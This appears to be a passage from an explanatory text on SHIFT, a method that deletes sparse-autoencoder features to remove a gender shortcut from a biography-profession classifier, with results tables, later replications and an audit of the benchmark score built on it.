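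Gender accuracy is thus a measure of demographic parity. Half of each gender are nurses in the balanced set, so a perfect classifier satisfies parity there, though not on the full dataset. But as with the sentiment classifier described earlier, parity on balanced data can hide unequal error rates. If a classifier were right about 95% of the women in each occupation and 75% of the men, its gender accuracy would be the ideal 50%, but its worst-group accuracy of 75% would reveal the difference. Neither measure would detect effects that cancel within one of the four groups, as they did among the invented surgeons.

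Gender accuracy does not measure leakage. The classifiers trained on the balanced data and the ambiguous set received the same representations, so a probe would predict gender equally well from them in both cases. Yet gender accuracy was 49.4% for the classifier trained on balanced data and 87.4% for the one trained on the ambiguous set.

### Sparse autoencoders

To repair the classifier without new labels, a person needs to see which signals it uses. The individual numbers in a representation are little help because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. For example, one number that influenced this classifier responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, capital letters, and digits.

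A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation x as a sum of a few components from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and the f in front of it is the strength of that feature in the text. The constant b is the same for every text. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of all the strengths)

The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero, so the network has to represent each text with only a few features. In practice, many features then correspond to something a person can recognise.

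Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for several points in every layer of Pythia-70M, each turning 512 numbers into 32,768 possible features. The training text was general and had no gender or occupation labels. They asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features and individual numbers from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most in the biography task scored 81.5 on average, and the most important individual numbers scored 36.0.

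The reconstruction from the features left out between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, and a person who inspects only the features can't see what is missing.

### SHIFT, step by step

Marks and colleagues call their repair SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Find the features behind the classifier's answers on the ambiguous set. The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss when its strength is set to zero. Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated it from gradients. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
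2. Have a person judge each feature, by reading the texts in which it is strongest and the words that become more or less likely when it is deleted. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession.
3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the language model processes a biography.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the ambiguous set.

One of the features the researchers deleted responded to words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. One of the features they kept responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

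Concept erasure starts from gender labels, but SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know beforehand that the shortcut is gender. Someone must still decide what counts as relevant. That is easy for "née" and "RN", but a feature for career breaks would raise the same dispute as the phrase "led a team" in the CV example.

### How much of the shortcut SHIFT removed

The table gives the results on the balanced set, with the last two columns calculated from the formulas above.

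| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Female nurses, male professors | Male nurses, female professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 individual numbers removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
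| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

SHIFT raised accuracy on male nurses and female professors by 60 points and lowered it on the other two groups by about 7. Marks and colleagues conclude that it almost completely removed the classifier's dependence on gender, but the figures before retraining don't quite support this. Female nurses and male professors averaged 92.5%, so neither group can have been below 85%. The worst group, at 76.0%, must therefore have been either male nurses or female professors. Those two groups averaged 84.5%, so the better one must have been at 93.0%. In the worst group's occupation, accuracy still differed between women and men by at least 9 points.

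The result after retraining is more convincing. Gender still predicted every label in the ambiguous set, so the classifier could have learned the shortcut again, but its gender accuracy fell to 52.0%. This suggests that the deletions had removed most of the gender information that was easy to use. It isn't proof, because the classifier could also have fit the data using profession alone. A swap test would be a useful further check.

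The comparisons in the table help to explain the improvement. For the second row, Marks and colleagues chose which individual numbers to remove by using the labels of the balanced set, an advantage that SHIFT did not have. The result was still much worse, so breaking the representations into features clearly mattered. When they used the same labels to choose 55 features, profession accuracy was 88.5%, exactly as with a person's judgement. (The published worst-group accuracy for that version, 62.9%, looks like an error. With equal groups, it would require an accuracy above 100% in another group.)

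The keyword method gives a linear classifier only the similarity between each biography and words such as "hospital", "patient", "faculty" and "tenure". Someone has to describe the intended signal in advance, but the method needs no autoencoder and nobody has to inspect features.

### The same test on larger models

Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards. In 2026, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* repeated the test on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

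| Classifier | 2B: profession | 2B: gender | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: gender | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
| Similarity to keywords | 90.1% | 50.2% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 50.0% | 91.5% |
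| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 50.2% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 50.0% | 90.5% |

The paper describes the gender column as how easily gender can be predicted from the representation. But its figures for Pythia-70M repeat those of Marks and colleagues, which come from the classifier's answers. A probe's accuracy would also be unlikely to fall from 79.5% to 50.2% just because the classifier's training data had changed. The column therefore probably measures demographic parity here too. (The 92.4% in the third row is slightly higher than the formulas allow, so the groups may not be exactly equal in size.)

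SHIFT without retraining shows how gender accuracy can be misleading. For the 2B model, gender accuracy was 51.6%, closer to 50% than in the original experiment, but profession accuracy rose by only about 3 points. By the formulas above, accuracy on female nurses and male professors fell from 99% to 74%. The classifier treated women and men more equally partly because it misclassified many people it had previously classified correctly. The deleted features probably also carried information about profession.

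Retraining solved this problem. But on the 9B model, the keyword method was only 1.3 points less accurate than retrained SHIFT and did slightly better in the worst group. SHIFT may add little when the model is large and anyone can describe the occupation in twenty words.

The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, finds influential features with a regression that favours few non-zero weights. On the 9B model it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, excluding the time a person spent judging features. After retraining, the classifier predicted profession with 96.9% accuracy.

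### When the autoencoder has no feature for the shortcut

A person can delete only the features that an autoencoder has found. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested SHIFT with many features missing. They kept only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each autoencoder for Pythia-70M.

| Autoencoders | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut down | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
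| Cut down, classifier retrained | 80.0% | 68.8% | 57.1% |
| Cut down, then trained on similar text | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |
| Cut down, then trained on similar text, classifier retrained | 93.2% | 52.1% | 88.5% |

With the cut-down autoencoders, retraining didn't help. Gender accuracy was 68.8%, which means the classifier still labelled women as nurses about 38 percentage points more often than men. The remaining gender information was presumably in the part of the representation that the features no longer covered, so deleting features couldn't remove it.

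Muhamed and colleagues restored most of the lost performance by training the autoencoders further. They used five biographies to search a large text collection for similar passages, and trained on the 8 million tokens they found. An engineer who plans to use SHIFT on CVs should therefore check that the autoencoder works well on CVs.

They also tried this extra training on the full autoencoders and report that worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. The 88.5% figure is doubtful. Their profession accuracy of 90.2% and gender accuracy of 53.4% imply an average accuracy of 86.8% for male nurses and female professors, and the worst group's accuracy can't be higher than that. The comparison may also be uneven. They chose features automatically, using labels from balanced data, but their results for the ordinary autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained using human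 judgement.

### Turning the test into a score for autoencoders

Researchers who design autoencoders need to know which designs are better, and they can't compare the features with the "true" ones because nobody knows what those are. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* proposed using SHIFT as a measure of quality. The reasoning is that a good autoencoder separates gender from profession, so deleting its gender features should leave a classifier that recognises professions well. The score is

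S = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

On the balanced set, A_base is the biased classifier's profession accuracy, A_ablated is the same classifier's accuracy after the deletions, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label. A score of 0 means the deletions did not improve accuracy, and a score of 1 means they raised it to A_oracle. In the original experiment, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

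Two automatic procedures replace the person. In the first, a language model reads a description of each influential feature and rates how related it is to gender and to profession. Its ratings agreed with human labels with a Cohen's κ of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The second procedure trains a separate classifier to predict gender and deletes the features that most influence that classifier. This takes seconds but requires gender labels, so it no longer tests whether someone could discover an unknown shortcut.

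In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the score as one of eight measures in a standard test suite, under the name Spurious Correlation Removal. They calculated it after deleting between 5 and 500 features and focused on the results for 20. For most designs, autoencoders with more features scored worse. They suggest that a larger autoencoder splits a broad concept into many narrow features, so deleting 20 would leave more of the concept in place. The exception was a design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together. Its advantage on Gemma 2 did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

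### An audit of the score

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the score in three ways and recommended that researchers stop using it. Chanin had also worked on SAEBench.

In the most direct check, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so that their quality could be measured exactly, and added a perfect reference made from the true features. With 10 features deleted, the reference scored below 11 of the 35. Across the trained autoencoders, the correlation between the score and true quality was +0.65 with 10 deletions, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so better autoencoders tended to get worse scores when many features were deleted.

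One likely reason is that a perfect autoencoder needs only one feature to represent a simple concept. Deleting ten features then removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need. Deleting ten features harms the classifier less when the autoencoder spreads the concept over all ten.

The other checks used real language models. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, and calculated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.031 with 10 deletions, or 0.086 with 500, for the difference to be reliable. Chanin also scored four autoencoders at different points in training. With 500 deletions, the scores fell as training continued, and with 10, they fell for two of the four. The 2024 proposal had reported that scores rose on average during training, with 50 deletions.

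The audit's artificial features may not resemble those of a language model, and the result depended on how Chanin generated them. The correlation with 10 deletions ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across variants of the data. This instability is a reason not to trust small differences in the score.

Researchers still use this test. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) applied it to language models trained repeatedly on text generated by their predecessors. The paper used the test as complementary evidence and relied mainly on sparse probing, which tests how well a few features predict a known attribute. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit.

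#### Ranking autoencoders and testing a repair

The audit shows that the score is a poor way to rank autoencoders, but the ambiguous and balanced sets may still be a good way to test a repair. If deleting certain features raises profession accuracy on the balanced set from 62% to 88%, the classifier makes fewer mistakes on the people in that set, whether or not the features match anything true about the language model. An engineer who only wanted an accurate classifier would have been right to prefer the 11 autoencoders that beat the perfect reference, if the differences were larger than the noise.

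The number of deletions can change the audit's result a great deal, which is a warning for engineers. Muhamed and colleagues tried between 1 and 200 deletions and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on separate validation data. SHIFT is meant for situations where engineers have no labelled exceptions to help them choose that number or confirm afterwards that the repair worked.

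A company in that position should collect some exceptions for testing, even if it can't find enough for training. With 200 male nurses and a true accuracy of 76%, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±6 points. That is precise enough to tell the original classifier from the repaired one, but not to tell SHIFT from a slightly better method.
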